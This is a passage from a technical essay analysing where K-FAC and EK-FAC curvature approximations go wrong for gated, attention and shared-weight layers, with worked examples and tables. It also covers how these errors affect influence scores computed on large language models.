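             =  Σᵢ (QᵀFQ − D)ᵢᵢ²  +  Σᵢ≠ⱼ (QᵀFQ)ᵢⱼ²
```

The second sum does not involve D, so no choice of eigenvalues can reduce it. EK-FAC makes the first sum zero by setting each Dᵢᵢ to (QᵀFQ)ᵢᵢ, the average squared gradient along eigenvector i. Its squared error is then the second sum, and K-FAC's is larger by the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of eigenvalues.

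The theorem concerns the eigenvalues and takes the eigenvectors as given. Hong and colleagues similarly describe EK-FAC as limited to rescaling the coordinates without rotating them. This matters even when the mechanisms are completely separate, because the eigenvectors are not always unique. If the two mechanisms in the first example each served 50% of inputs, A and S would both be half the identity matrix, and any two perpendicular directions would be eigenvectors. EK-FAC would still be exact with e₁ and e₂. With the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, every squared component of a and g would be one half on every input. All four EK-FAC eigenvalues would then be 0.25, the same as K-FAC's, and the relative error would be 71%. The theorem holds for both choices, so it does not determine which to use. The same ambiguity arises with 100 equally frequent mechanisms.

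Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but near ties have almost the same effect. If A has 0.501 and 0.499 on its diagonal, an off-diagonal entry of 0.001 rotates its eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees.

The guarantee also requires that the eigenvalues come from the same average that defines F. Suppose someone computed A and S from all the data in the first example but measured EK-FAC's eigenvalues on a single input from the larger group. The eigenvalues would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the relative error would be 78%, worse than K-FAC's 67%. In training, EK-FAC usually recomputes the eigenvectors only occasionally and remeasures the eigenvalues at every step. The theorem then covers a comparison with K-FAC on the same old eigenvectors, but not with a freshly computed K-FAC. Frequent remeasuring helps in practice. The later version of *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored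 Eigenbasis* reports that, in a small digit classifier whose eigenvectors were refreshed every 100 steps, EK-FAC drifted from the exact matrix far more slowly than K-FAC.

Optimisers and influence functions use the inverse of the curvature matrix, and a closer approximation to the matrix need not have a closer inverse, as the same paper acknowledges. For example, the closest diagonal matrix to the one with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) is the identity. But the inverse of the original matrix has about 5.26 in each diagonal entry, so the diagonal matrix with the closest inverse has about 0.19 in each. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.1 to 1, and the smallest eigenvalues have the largest effect on the inverse.

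### Overlapping mechanisms

In the examples so far, the mechanisms use perpendicular directions. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, think it highly unlikely that real networks are organised this way, because it would limit how many circuits a given set of weights could hold. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one parts and allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the parts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Both are reasons to expect overlap, but they don't measure how much there is.

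For the third example, let w = (1, 1)/√2, the unit vector at 45 degrees to e₁. Half the inputs have a = e₁ and g = ±e₁, and the other half have a = w and g = ±w. Each mechanism is a single weight pattern, e₁e₁ᵀ or wwᵀ. The matrices are:

```
A  =  S  =  [ 0.75  0.25 ]
            [ 0.25  0.25 ]

F      =  [ 0.625   0.125   0.125   0.125 ]
          [ 0.125   0.125   0.125   0.125 ]
          [ 0.125   0.125   0.125   0.125 ]
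          [ 0.125   0.125   0.125   0.125 ]

A ⊗ S  =  [ 0.5625  0.1875  0.1875  0.0625 ]
          [ 0.1875  0.1875  0.0625  0.0625 ]
          [ 0.1875  0.0625  0.1875  0.0625 ]
          [ 0.0625  0.0625  0.0625  0.0625 ]
```

Every entry of K-FAC's matrix differs from the corresponding entry of F by 0.0625, some too high and some too low. F has eigenvalues 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. A and S each have eigenvalues of about 0.854 and 0.146, so K-FAC's matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.729, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.021. The leading eigenvector of each factor lies at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two mechanisms, and the other eigenvector is perpendicular to it.

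Remeasuring the eigenvalues changes nothing. Because the leading eigenvector v₁ is equally far from e₁ and w, (a·v₁)² is 0.854 on every input, and so is (g·u₁)². The squared components along the other eigenvectors are always 0.146. None of these quantities varies, so their covariances are zero, and the average of each product equals the product of the averages. EK-FAC's matrix is therefore identical to K-FAC's. Writing F in the coordinates of these eigenvectors shows where the error is:

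```
[ 0.729   0       0       0.125 ]
[ 0       0.125   0.125   0     ]
[ 0       0.125   0.125   0     ]
[ 0.125   0       0       0.021 ]
```

EK-FAC has the right diagonal but drops the four off-diagonal entries of 0.125. The norm of this error is 0.25 and the norm of F is 0.79, so the relative error is about 32%. K-FAC's matrix is the closest Kronecker product to F in this example, so choosing different factors would not reduce its error.

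In this example, EK-FAC keeps no information about which activations occur with which output gradients. Suppose we swap the gradients, so that a = e₁ occurs with g = ±w, and a = w with g = ±e₁. The eigenvectors and all four measured eigenvalues stay the same, but the exact curvature falls from 0.625 to 0.5 along the original mechanisms' patterns and rises from 0.5 to 0.625 along the mismatched patterns we₁ᵀ and e₁wᵀ. K-FAC and EK-FAC give 0.5625 for all four patterns under either pairing.

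### Blur from averaging and blur from factoring

The exact block does not separate the overlapping mechanisms either. Its two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, written as weight patterns, are

```
eigenvalue 0.75:   [ 0.87   0.29 ]      eigenvalue 0.25:   [  0.5   −0.5 ]
                   [ 0.29   0.29 ]                         [ −0.5   −0.5 ]
```

These are the sum and the difference of the two mechanisms, rescaled to length one. Both have rank two, so neither has the form uvᵀ of a single mechanism. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, but the patterns e₁e₁ᵀ and wwᵀ are only 60 degrees apart in the space of weights, so they can't both be such eigenvectors. Averaging over inputs mixes the two mechanisms before any factoring.

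The leading eigenvector of F is 30 degrees away from each mechanism, and K-FAC's is 31.4 degrees away, so nearly all of this deviation comes from averaging rather than factoring. The main error from factoring is added curvature in directions where the exact curvature is zero. These directions account for a sixth of K-FAC's total curvature. For example, raising the weight from input 1 to output 2 and lowering the weight from input 2 to output 1 by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged on every input, but K-FAC gives this change a curvature of 0.125.

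Those zeros make it possible to recover both mechanisms from F, and how much curvature each contributes, even though neither is an eigenvector. Every pattern orthogonal to the zero-curvature directions is a combination of e₁e₁ᵀ and wwᵀ, and such a combination has rank one only if one of the two is absent. The weight gradient gaᵀ on a single input always has rank one, so anyone who knows this can rule out every pattern except multiples of e₁e₁ᵀ and wwᵀ. K-FAC and EK-FAC assign nonzero curvature to the zero-curvature directions, so the mechanisms can't be recovered this way from either approximation.

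Averaging over inputs can also remove the evidence of separate mechanisms, even without K-FAC's independence assumption. If all four pairings of e₁ and e₂ are equally common, F is 0.25 times the identity matrix, and K-FAC reproduces it exactly. But four equally common pairings of the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 give the same F, so even the exact block cannot distinguish between these two sets of mechanisms. A perfect match between K-FAC and F is therefore not evidence about whether F's eigenvectors are mechanisms.

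When mechanisms overlap only slightly, factoring can move the eigenvectors much further from the mechanisms than averaging does. In the first example, with its 60% and 40% groups, tilting the second mechanism's activation and output gradient by 10 degrees towards e₁ leaves the exact block's two leading eigenvectors about 3 and 5 degrees away from the mechanisms. The corresponding EK-FAC eigenvectors are 22 and 36 degrees away. The tilt raises EK-FAC's relative error from zero to 53%. K-FAC's error after the tilt is 65%.

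The difference arises because the overlap between two weight patterns is the product of two cosines, one for the angle between their input directions and one for the angle between their output directions. After the tilt, both angles are 80 degrees and each cosine is 0.17, so the patterns overlap by 0.03 in F, while the activations overlap by 0.17 in A and the output gradients by 0.17 in S. Two mechanisms with the same input direction but perpendicular output directions do not overlap in F. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, so random weight patterns overlap by around 1/4,096. How much the eigenvectors mix also depends on the gaps between the mechanisms' curvatures, and many of those gaps could also be small in a layer with thousands of mechanisms.

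## Why gates, attention and shared weights break the assumption

In the previous section's examples, we chose which activations occur with which output gradients. In a real network, the architecture creates much of this pairing. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by numbers that the network computed from the activations in the forward pass, such as whether a unit was on or how much attention a token received. These numbers become part of g, so g depends on a even in a network with random weights.

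### Units that switch on and off

In a layer with rectified linear units (ReLUs), unit i computes wᵢ·a, where wᵢ is its row of the weight matrix, and passes the result through the ReLU. If rᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the unit's value after the ReLU, then gᵢ equals rᵢ when wᵢ·a is positive and zero otherwise. The activation vector a therefore determines whether the ReLU sets gᵢ to zero.

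Let 1ᵢ equal 1 on inputs where unit i fires and 0 elsewhere. The curvature matrix for the unit's incoming weights is

```
exact:   E[ 1ᵢ rᵢ² aaᵀ ]
K-FAC:   E[ 1ᵢ rᵢ² ]  ×  E[ aaᵀ ]
```

A unit's weights have zero gradient on inputs where the unit doesn't fire, so only the inputs where it fires contribute to its block of the exact curvature matrix. K-FAC approximates each unit's block by multiplying the same activation factor A by a single number, so every unit gets the same directions of high and low curvature, in the same proportions, whether it fires on half of all inputs or on one in a thousand.

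An older alternative is to keep a separate matrix for each unit. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) calls these matrices unitwise Fisher matrices and computes them using a "Fisher modulus", a number calculated for each unit on each input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, the matrices would take about 275 gigabytes, compared with 134 megabytes for A and S. They also omit the curvature between different units, some of which K-FAC retains.

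*Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks* (Amari, Karakida and Oizumi, 2018) analyses very wide networks with random weights. In its formula for a unit's own weights, the squared slope of the nonlinear function is averaged jointly with the activations. Later layers contribute only a factor common to all units in the layer. So a unit's on/off state makes its output gradient depend on its input even before training.

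### A calculation with Gaussian inputs

We can isolate the effect of the on/off state by removing every other source of dependence. Let the activations a be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be independent of them with a mean square of 1. The unit has a weight vector w of norm 1 and fires when w·a exceeds a threshold t, so its bias is −t.

With these inputs, A is the identity matrix. K-FAC therefore gives the unit's weights the same curvature in every direction, equal to the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires. The exact curvature is the same in directions perpendicular to w, because those components of a are independent of whether the unit fires. Along w, the exact curvature is the firing fraction times the average of (w·a)² over the inputs on which the unit fires. For a Gaussian, this average is

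```
1  +  t φ(t) / Q(t)
```

where φ(t) is the height of the Gaussian density at t and Q(t) is the probability of exceeding t. At a threshold of 1, φ is 0.242 and Q is 0.159, so the average is about 2.5. K-FAC in effect uses 1, the average over all inputs.

| Threshold | Inputs on which the unit fires | Average (w·a)² when it fires | Average w·a when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.80 |
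| 1 | 16% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10.8 | 3.3 |

The error grows as firing becomes rarer, because a unit with a high threshold fires only on inputs with a large component along w.

At a threshold of 0, K-FAC's block for the unit's own weights is exact. The inputs a and −a have the same aaᵀ, and the unit fires on exactly one of them, so averaging aaᵀ over the inputs on which it fires gives the same result as averaging over all inputs. This argument applies only when the inputs are symmetric about zero, so it does not cover activations from an earlier ReLU layer, which are never negative.

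K-FAC's entries linking the weights to the bias are wrong even at a threshold of 0. The bias input is always 1, so the exact entry along w is the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires times the average of w·a over those inputs, or 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. K-FAC's entry is zero because w·a averages zero over all inputs.

K-FAC's entries between units can also be wrong. Suppose two units have perpendicular weight vectors w₁ and w₂, thresholds of 0 and the same later gradient r. When both fire, w₁·a and w₂·a are both positive. The exact entry between the first unit's weights along w₁ and the second unit's weights along w₂ is therefore positive, about 0.16, but K-FAC again gives zero.

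Amari and colleagues prove that, for independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero, a single unit's Fisher matrix is a diagonal matrix plus a rank-two matrix of weight-bias correlations. In the example above, K-FAC keeps only the diagonal part. They also show that the entries between different units of a random network shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's width. But they warn that dropping these entries can approximate the inverse poorly, because many small entries add up.

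The error that a unit's on/off state causes in K-FAC can be modest when measured over the unit's whole weight block. With 4,096 inputs of equal variance and a threshold of 2, the relative error is about 7%, excluding the bias, because it affects a single direction. But that direction determines which inputs the unit responds to, so the error matters to anyone trying to infer the unit's function from its curvature.

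EK-FAC can correct the curvature along w only if w is an eigenvector of A, which all the units share. Suppose w lies halfway between two of these eigenvectors, the threshold is 1, and one eigenvector of S picks out this unit alone. Divided by the firing fraction, the EK-FAC curvature is then 1.76 both along w and along the perpendicular direction in their plane, while the exact values are 2.53 along w and 1 along the perpendicular. Many layers have several times as many units as inputs, so most of their units cannot each have a separate eigenvector of A.

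### Gated layers

Many language models contain gated multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is the part of the model that processes each token separately. In the gated version, one weight matrix computes a set of values and another computes the gates that multiply them:

```
h  =  (W_up a) ∘ σ(W_gate a)
```

Here σ is a nonlinear function and ∘ multiplies matching entries. If output i of the "up" matrix rises slightly, hᵢ rises by the same amount times the value of gate i. With r now standing for the gradient with respect to h, the gradients for the up matrix are

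```
output gradient:   g     =  σ(W_gate a) ∘ r
weight gradient:   g aᵀ  =  [ σ(W_gate a) ∘ r ] aᵀ
```

The activation a is both the layer's input and an input to the gate. The exact curvature for row i of the up matrix is the average of aaᵀ weighted by rᵢ² and by the squared value of gate i. A ReLU's on/off state only determines which inputs count, but a gate can also give some of them much more weight than others.

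In the Gaussian calculation, suppose σ is a ReLU and the gate's weight vector has length one. At a threshold of 0, the exact curvature of the up weights along the gate's direction is 3 times K-FAC's value. At a threshold of 1, the ratio is 5.2, compared with 2.5 for the ungated unit.

The gradient for the gate matrix is similar, with the slope of σ times the up value in place of the gate's value. The MLP's last matrix takes h as its input, and its output gradient has no gate factor from the same MLP, although it can still depend on h through later layers.

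K-FAC averages over gate patterns, which keeps how strongly each gate opens on average but loses which inputs open it. Suppose a gate opens only on French text, which makes up 1% of the data, and the rest is English. Suppose French and English activations also have equal lengths and lie along orthogonal directions. The exact curvature of this gate's up weights is then zero along every English direction. But K-FAC multiplies the unit's average squared gradient by A, which comes mostly from English text, so it assigns 99% of the unit's curvature to the English directions.

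### Attention weights

Attention is the part of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that moves information between tokens. At each position p, an attention head computes weights αₚₜ that add up to 1 over the tokens t it can read. It does this by comparing a query vector from position p with a key vector from each token. The head then adds up value vectors in proportion to these weights. If W_V is the value matrix and δₚ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at position p, then

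```
output at position p:          oₚ  =  Σₜ αₚₜ W_V aₜ
output gradient at token t:    gₜ  =  Σₚ αₚₜ δₚ
weight gradient:               Σₜ gₜ aₜᵀ  =  Σₚ δₚ ( Σₜ αₚₜ aₜ )ᵀ
```

For the value matrix, the output gradient at a token depends on how strongly other positions attend to it, and this attention depends on the token's own activation through its key. If no position attends to the token, the gradient is zero.

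This dependence remains even if the network has no other nonlinear functions. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network with a single attention layer, without the softmax that normally turns scores into weights. The derivative of an output with respect to a value vector is then the query-key score for that pair of tokens. K-FAC is inexact for the value and key matrices of this network even with squared loss. It is exact for the query matrix, but only if the data consist of a single sequence.

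For example, suppose that in every sequence an attention head reads two tokens for one prediction. It gives an attention weight of 0.9 to a token with activation e₁ = (1, 0) and 0.1 to a token with activation e₂ = (0, 1). The gradient at the head's output is ±u, where u is a unit vector and the sign is random. The weight gradient is then ±u(0.9, 0.1)ᵀ, so the exact curvature is 0.9² = 0.81 along ue₁ᵀ and 0.1² = 0.01 along ue₂ᵀ.

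K-FAC treats the two tokens as separate examples and weights each by one half in the activation factor, no matter how much attention it received. The gradient factor along u is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so K-FAC gives both patterns a curvature of 0.41. That is about half the true value for the token the head mostly reads and 41 times the true value for the token it barely reads. K-FAC would therefore give the same curvature for a head that reads one kind of token as for a head that reads both kinds equally often.

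### Sums over tokens

A transformer's weight gradient on a sequence is a sum over tokens, so multiplying it by its own transpose gives

```
Σₜ  aₜaₜᵀ ⊗ gₜgₜᵀ     +     Σ  aₜaₛᵀ ⊗ gₜgₛᵀ
                           t≠s
```

For a sequence of 512 tokens, the first sum has 512 terms, one per token, and the second has 261,632 cross-token terms.

Many of these cross-token terms pair gradients from different predictions, and they average to zero because the sampled labels at different positions are independent once the input is fixed. The rest come from single predictions that depend on the layer's outputs at several tokens. This happens in earlier layers because attention lets one prediction draw on many tokens. After the last attention layer, the cross-token terms vanish because each prediction depends only on the layer's output at its own token.

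The same problem arose earlier with convolutional networks. In *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, Grosse and Martens (2016) considered it fairly harmless to assume equal statistics at every location, since a convolution already treats locations alike. The assumption that output gradients at different locations are uncorrelated described the networks they examined quite well, although it sounds more severe. Grosse and colleagues consider it unclear whether such assumptions are justified for transformers.

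Eschenhagen and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying K-FAC to shared weights. For a sequence of T tokens, these variants use

```
K-FAC-expand:    A = (1/T) Σₜ aₜaₜᵀ             S = Σₜ gₜgₜᵀ
K-FAC-reduce:    A = āāᵀ, with ā = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ     S = ĝĝᵀ, with ĝ = Σₜ gₜ
```

and then average A and S over sequences. K-FAC-expand drops the cross-token terms and treats each token as a separate example. K-FAC-reduce keeps some of their effect, because it adds up the gradients before squaring them. However, it already loses the pairing within a single sequence, because it replaces Σₜ aₜ ⊗ gₜ with ā ⊗ ĝ.

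Each variant suits a different kind of loss. K-FAC-expand is exact for deep linear networks with squared loss when every token has its own term in the loss, as in language modelling. K-FAC-reduce is exact for such networks when the model sums or averages over positions and makes one prediction for the whole input, as in image classification. Self-attention makes both variants inexact, so these results do not show which is better for a transformer.

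The choice between K-FAC-expand and K-FAC-reduce made little difference to the number of training steps. Eschenhagen and colleagues used both to train a vision transformer to a fixed accuracy. K-FAC-expand needed 72% of the steps that a well-tuned reference optimiser took, and K-FAC-reduce needed 76%. On a small language model, K-FAC-reduce computed the curvature in 70% of the time that K-FAC-expand took.

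The variants differed more when the same researchers used the curvature to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in an image classifier. Without data augmentation, the average negative log-probability of the correct test label (lower is better) was 0.42 with K-FAC-expand and 0.70 with K-FAC-reduce. With augmentation, the values were 0.24 and 0.35. Similar training speed is therefore weak evidence that two curvature approximations are interchangeable in other uses.

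### Fitting EK-FAC on a language model

Grosse and colleagues fit EK-FAC only to the MLP weights of their language models and hold the attention weights fixed. These MLPs have no separate gate matrix, so only the slope of their nonlinear function acts as a gate. Attention still affects the fit because later attention layers carry gradients from predictions at other tokens back to the MLP at a given token.

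They run the model on real text, sample a label at every position without changing the input text, and backpropagate from the sum of the labels' log-probabilities. They compute A and S, and hence the eigenvectors, as if all tokens were independent. But to measure the eigenvalues, they sum the weight gradients of all the tokens in each sequence, then average the squared components of these sums over sequences.

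Using summed gradients for the eigenvalues matters because the correlation between tokens differs from one direction to another. If the gradients at T tokens were independent with mean zero, the average square of their sum would be T times the average square of a single token's gradient. If they were identical, it would be T² times as large. With 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammatical roles to be closer to the first case and directions related to a text's overall topic to be closer to the second. Multiplying K-FAC's whole matrix by one constant can't correct both kinds of direction.

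Suppose two tokens contribute gradients of 2 and 1 along the same eigenvector, both from the same prediction. The summed gradient is 3, which gives the correct curvature of 9. Squaring the two gradients separately would give 4 + 1 = 5. If the gradients were 2 and −1, the correct curvature would be 1, but separate squares would still give 5.

The summed gradients give the correct curvature along each eigenvector, but EK-FAC still discards the off-diagonal entries between eigenvectors. Grosse and colleagues warn that these entries could be significant if the correlations between tokens do not align with the eigenvectors.

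### Two tokens and one prediction

A small example shows what these off-diagonal entries contain. In every sequence, two tokens feed one later prediction. The first token has activation √2 e₁ and output gradient ±√2 e₁, and the second has activation e₂ and output gradient ±e₂. Both gradients have the same random sign because they come from the same prediction. The summed weight gradient is

```
±  [ 2   0 ]
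   [ 0   1 ]
```

The two tokens thus contribute a gradient of 2 to the weight from input 1 to output 1, and a gradient of 1 to the weight from input 2 to output 2. For these two weights, the exact curvature matrix and EK-FAC's are

```
exact  =  [ 4   2 ]        EK-FAC  =  [ 4   0 ]
          [ 2   1 ]                   [ 0   1 ]
```

The exact matrix has eigenvalues 5 and 0. The curvature is 5 along the direction (2, 1)/√5, which changes both weights in proportion to their gradients. It is 0 along (1, −2)/√5, which raises the first weight and lowers the second by twice as much, so the effects on the prediction cancel to first order.

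EK-FAC has the correct curvature for each weight on its own, but its matrix doesn't account for both weights affecting the same prediction. It gives a curvature of (4×4 + 1×1)/5 = 3.4 along (2, 1)/√5, where the correct value is 5, and (1×4 + 4×1)/5 = 1.6 along (1, −2)/√5, where the correct value is 0. Using summed gradients makes no difference here, because only one token contributes to each eigenvector.

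The two forms of K-FAC make different errors on the same example:

| Method | Curvature along (2, 1)/√5 | Curvature along (1, −2)/√5 | Curvature of each of the other two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| EK-FAC with summed gradients | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| K-FAC-expand | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| K-FAC-reduce | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

K-FAC-reduce correctly assigns zero curvature along (1, −2)/√5, but it also assigns curvature to the weights from input 1 to output 2 and from input 2 to output 1, which don't affect the prediction. K-FAC-expand assigns these two weights even more curvature, while EK-FAC correctly assigns them none.

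Neither more data nor a different choice of eigenvectors for A and S would remove EK-FAC's error in this example. Every eigenvector that EK-FAC builds from those factors is a weight pattern uvᵀ, which has rank one. The pattern with curvature 5 has rank two because it combines a contribution from each token. In a sequence of 512 tokens, one prediction can produce a weight gradient of rank up to 512.

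## What influence scores keep and lose

An influence score estimates how much adding a training example would change a chosen model output, called the query, such as the log-probability a language model gives to a particular answer. Computing the score requires the inverse of a curvature matrix, which researchers often approximate with EK-FAC for large models.

### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss J over N examples. Adding an example with a small weight ε changes the objective to J + εL, where L is the loss on that example. The slope is zero at the new minimum, so ∇J + ε∇L = 0. As ε grows from zero, the weights must move in a way that keeps this sum at zero:

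```
H (dθ/dε)  +  ∇L  =  0        differentiate with respect to ε, at ε = 0
dθ/dε  =  H⁻¹ r               where r = −∇L
influence score  =  qᵀ H⁻¹ r  by the chain rule
```

Here r is the gradient of the training example's log-probability and q is the gradient of the query's. Both use the actual text, not sampled labels. Adding one copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the predicted change in the query's log-probability is the score divided by N.

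A simple model has one weight, which is its prediction for every example. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. If 100 examples average 5, training sets the weight to 5. For a new example with the value 10, r is 5, and the formula predicts that the weight will rise by 5/100 = 0.05. Retraining on all 101 examples would raise it to their average, an increase of 0.0495.

### When training has not converged

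Large networks do not meet the conditions of this derivation. Their training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, many different weights may fit the data equally well, and the Hessian may have zero or negative eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which they take from a 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues. It describes how the weights would move from their current values to minimise the sum of three terms:

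- the average change in the model's outputs on the training data, measured by a Bregman divergence (the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation from the old one)
- ε times the loss on the added example
- λ/2 times the squared distance from the current weights

For softmax cross-entropy, the Bregman divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. The correct labels of the old examples cancel out, so this objective does not reward the model for fitting them better. When ε is zero, the current weights minimise the objective, whether or not training has finished. Differentiating as before gives

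```
influence score  =  qᵀ (Gauss-Newton matrix + λI)⁻¹ r
```

The damping constant λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes changes to the weights, so changing λ changes the quantity that the score estimates.

Suppose training in the one-weight example had stopped with the weight at 3. Retraining to convergence with the new example would move the weight to about 5.05, mostly by finishing the interrupted training. The PBRF excludes that part of the movement. Here r is 7, so the predicted movement is 7/100 = 0.07 without damping and 0.035 with a damping of 1.

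Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large nonlinear changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation of the model's representations. They test how well their scores match the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF matches the effects of training they want to understand.

### Two gradients and the matrix between them

K-FAC does not record which activations occurred with which output gradients, which could make influence scores based on it confuse mechanisms. The main argument against this is that K-FAC's averaging and factoring affect only the matrix between the gradients q and r. Each gradient comes from a single text and still combines each token's activation with that token's own output gradient. If a training example uses a mechanism that is active on one input in a million, its gradient therefore contains that mechanism at full strength.

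That matrix still has a large effect, because its inverse divides each component of the gradients by the curvature in that direction. Let a_q and g_q be the activation and output gradient at one query token, and a_r and g_r those at one training token. With undamped K-FAC, the layer's score for this pair of tokens is

```
(a_q ⊗ g_q)ᵀ (A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹) (a_r ⊗ g_r)  =  (a_qᵀ A⁻¹ a_r)  ×  (g_qᵀ S⁻¹ g_r)
```

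The score is the product of two similarities, one between the activations and one between the output gradients. Each similarity is larger when the shared direction is rare in the data. But the score does not depend on how often the activation and gradient directions occur together in the data. For longer texts, the score sums these products over all pairs of a query token and a training token.

EK-FAC and damping both break the product. If vⱼ and uᵢ are the eigenvectors of A and S, and Λᵢⱼ is the measured eigenvalue for each combination, the damped EK-FAC score is

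```
Σᵢⱼ  (a_q·vⱼ)(a_r·vⱼ)(g_q·uᵢ)(g_r·uᵢ)  /  (Λᵢⱼ + λ)
```

The score splits into two factors only if its denominator does. K-FAC's eigenvalues are products, but adding the damping term λ to them prevents the denominator from splitting. EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues usually do not split even without damping. In the earlier example with two overlapping mechanisms, they happened to equal K-FAC's, so the undamped EK-FAC score is still a product of similarities.

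### Scores in the 60/40 example

In the earlier example with two separate mechanisms, 60% of inputs pair the activation e₁ with the gradient ±e₁, and 40% pair e₂ with ±e₂. The exact curvature is 0.6 for the first mechanism and 0.4 for the second. K-FAC approximates these as 0.36 and 0.16. The table gives the influence score for a query and a training example with the same activation and the same output gradient, including its sign.

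| Activation, output gradient | Exact, undamped | K-FAC, undamped | Exact, damping 0.01 | K-FAC, damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁, e₁ (60% of inputs) | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| e₂, e₂ (40% of inputs) | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.44 | 5.88 |
| e₁, e₂ (never occurs) | no limit | 4.17 | 100 | 4 |

The exact score is higher for the smaller group because fewer existing examples constrain its mechanism, so one more example changes it more. K-FAC exaggerates this effect. Suppose a mechanism is active on a fraction p of inputs, its activation and gradient have length one, and no other mechanism uses their directions. Its undamped score is then 1/p with the exact matrix and 1/p² with K-FAC.

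The exaggeration does not change the ranking for a query that uses only one of the mechanisms, because with either matrix, all training examples of the query's type get equal scores and all others get zero. But it can change the ranking for a query that uses both. Suppose the query has one token of each type. One training text has two tokens of the larger type, and another has one token of the smaller type. Without damping, the exact scores are 3.33 and 2.5, so the first text ranks higher. K-FAC gives 5.56 and 6.25, so the second text ranks higher.

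For the combination that never occurs, K-FAC instead underestimates the score. No existing example constrains the weight from input 1 to output 2, so only the damping limits how far a new example can move it, and the exact score is 1/0.01 = 100. K-FAC assigns this weight a curvature of 0.24, as if the existing data constrained it, and gives a score of 4. It ranks the new combination below the ordinary pair from the smaller group, although the new combination's exact score is about 40 times higher. EK-FAC gives all the exact scores in this example because its eigenvectors are e₁ and e₂.

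The score of 100 depends entirely on the damping, and with a damping of 0.001 it would be about 1,000. An example already in the training data adds some curvature of its own, so its exact curvature is rarely zero, though it can still be far below the damping.

Damping also hides some of K-FAC's errors. With a damping of 0.01, a mechanism active on one input in ten scores 9.1 with the exact matrix and 50 with K-FAC. If it is active on one input in a thousand, the scores are 91 and 100, because both curvatures are so small that the damping mostly determines the score.

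### Separating mechanisms that overlap

Inverting the curvature can separate mechanisms that its eigenvectors mix. In the earlier overlapping example, half the inputs use the pattern e₁e₁ᵀ and half use wwᵀ, where w lies at 45 degrees to e₁. The weight gradients of two inputs have a dot product of 1 if the inputs use the same mechanism and 0.5 if they use different ones, so dot products alone only partly separate the mechanisms. With the exact matrix and no damping, the influence score is 2 for inputs with the same mechanism and 0 for inputs with different ones. K-FAC and EK-FAC give 4 and 0, which doubles the score within a mechanism but still separates the two completely.

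This works because the activations of the two mechanisms are linearly independent, which makes the similarity between them, a_qᵀA⁻¹a_r, zero. It can fail with more mechanisms. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has three equally common mechanisms, xxᵀ, with x at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The exact scores are 3 within a mechanism and 0 between mechanisms. K-FAC gives 4 and 1, so each training example appears to influence queries it would not affect. EK-FAC's result depends on which eigenvectors the software returns, because A and S are both half the identity matrix. With e₁ and e₂, its scores between different mechanisms are 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33 instead of 0.

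The exact block completely separates mechanisms whose weight patterns are linearly independent. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, up to 16.8 million patterns can be linearly independent. K-FAC is guaranteed to separate mechanisms only if their activations or their output gradients are linearly independent, which is possible for at most 4,096 mechanisms. Influence scores can therefore lose information when the curvature is factored, even though both gradients in the score preserve the pairings between activations and output gradients.

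### The first large-scale use

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They studied four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and the score estimated how much a 512-token training sequence raised the completion's log-probability.

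"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" fits EK-FAC once per model. It then multiplies each query gradient by the inverse curvature and takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate training sequence. The paper acknowledges that it probably misses some influence because it covers only the MLP weights. For the largest models, it also ignores some of the curvature within each layer to save memory.

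Once EK-FAC is fitted, most of the remaining work is computing training gradients. Doing this for the whole training corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes two ways to reduce this work. The first is to score only the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query, but this favours sequences with similar wording. The second is to scan unfiltered text for many queries at once. To fit those queries in memory, this method multiplies each query gradient by the inverse curvature and compresses the result to a rank-32 matrix. The compression has a negligible effect on the scores.

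They set the damping in each layer to 0.1 times the average eigenvalue. That is small compared with the average curvature, but not necessarily compared with that of a rare mechanism. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 equally frequent mechanisms and 10,000 weights, the average eigenvalue is 0.0001, so the damping would be 0.00001. The exact score would be about 100 for a combination that occurs in the data and 100,000 for one that does not. K-FAC would give about 9,100 for both.

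### What the validation covers

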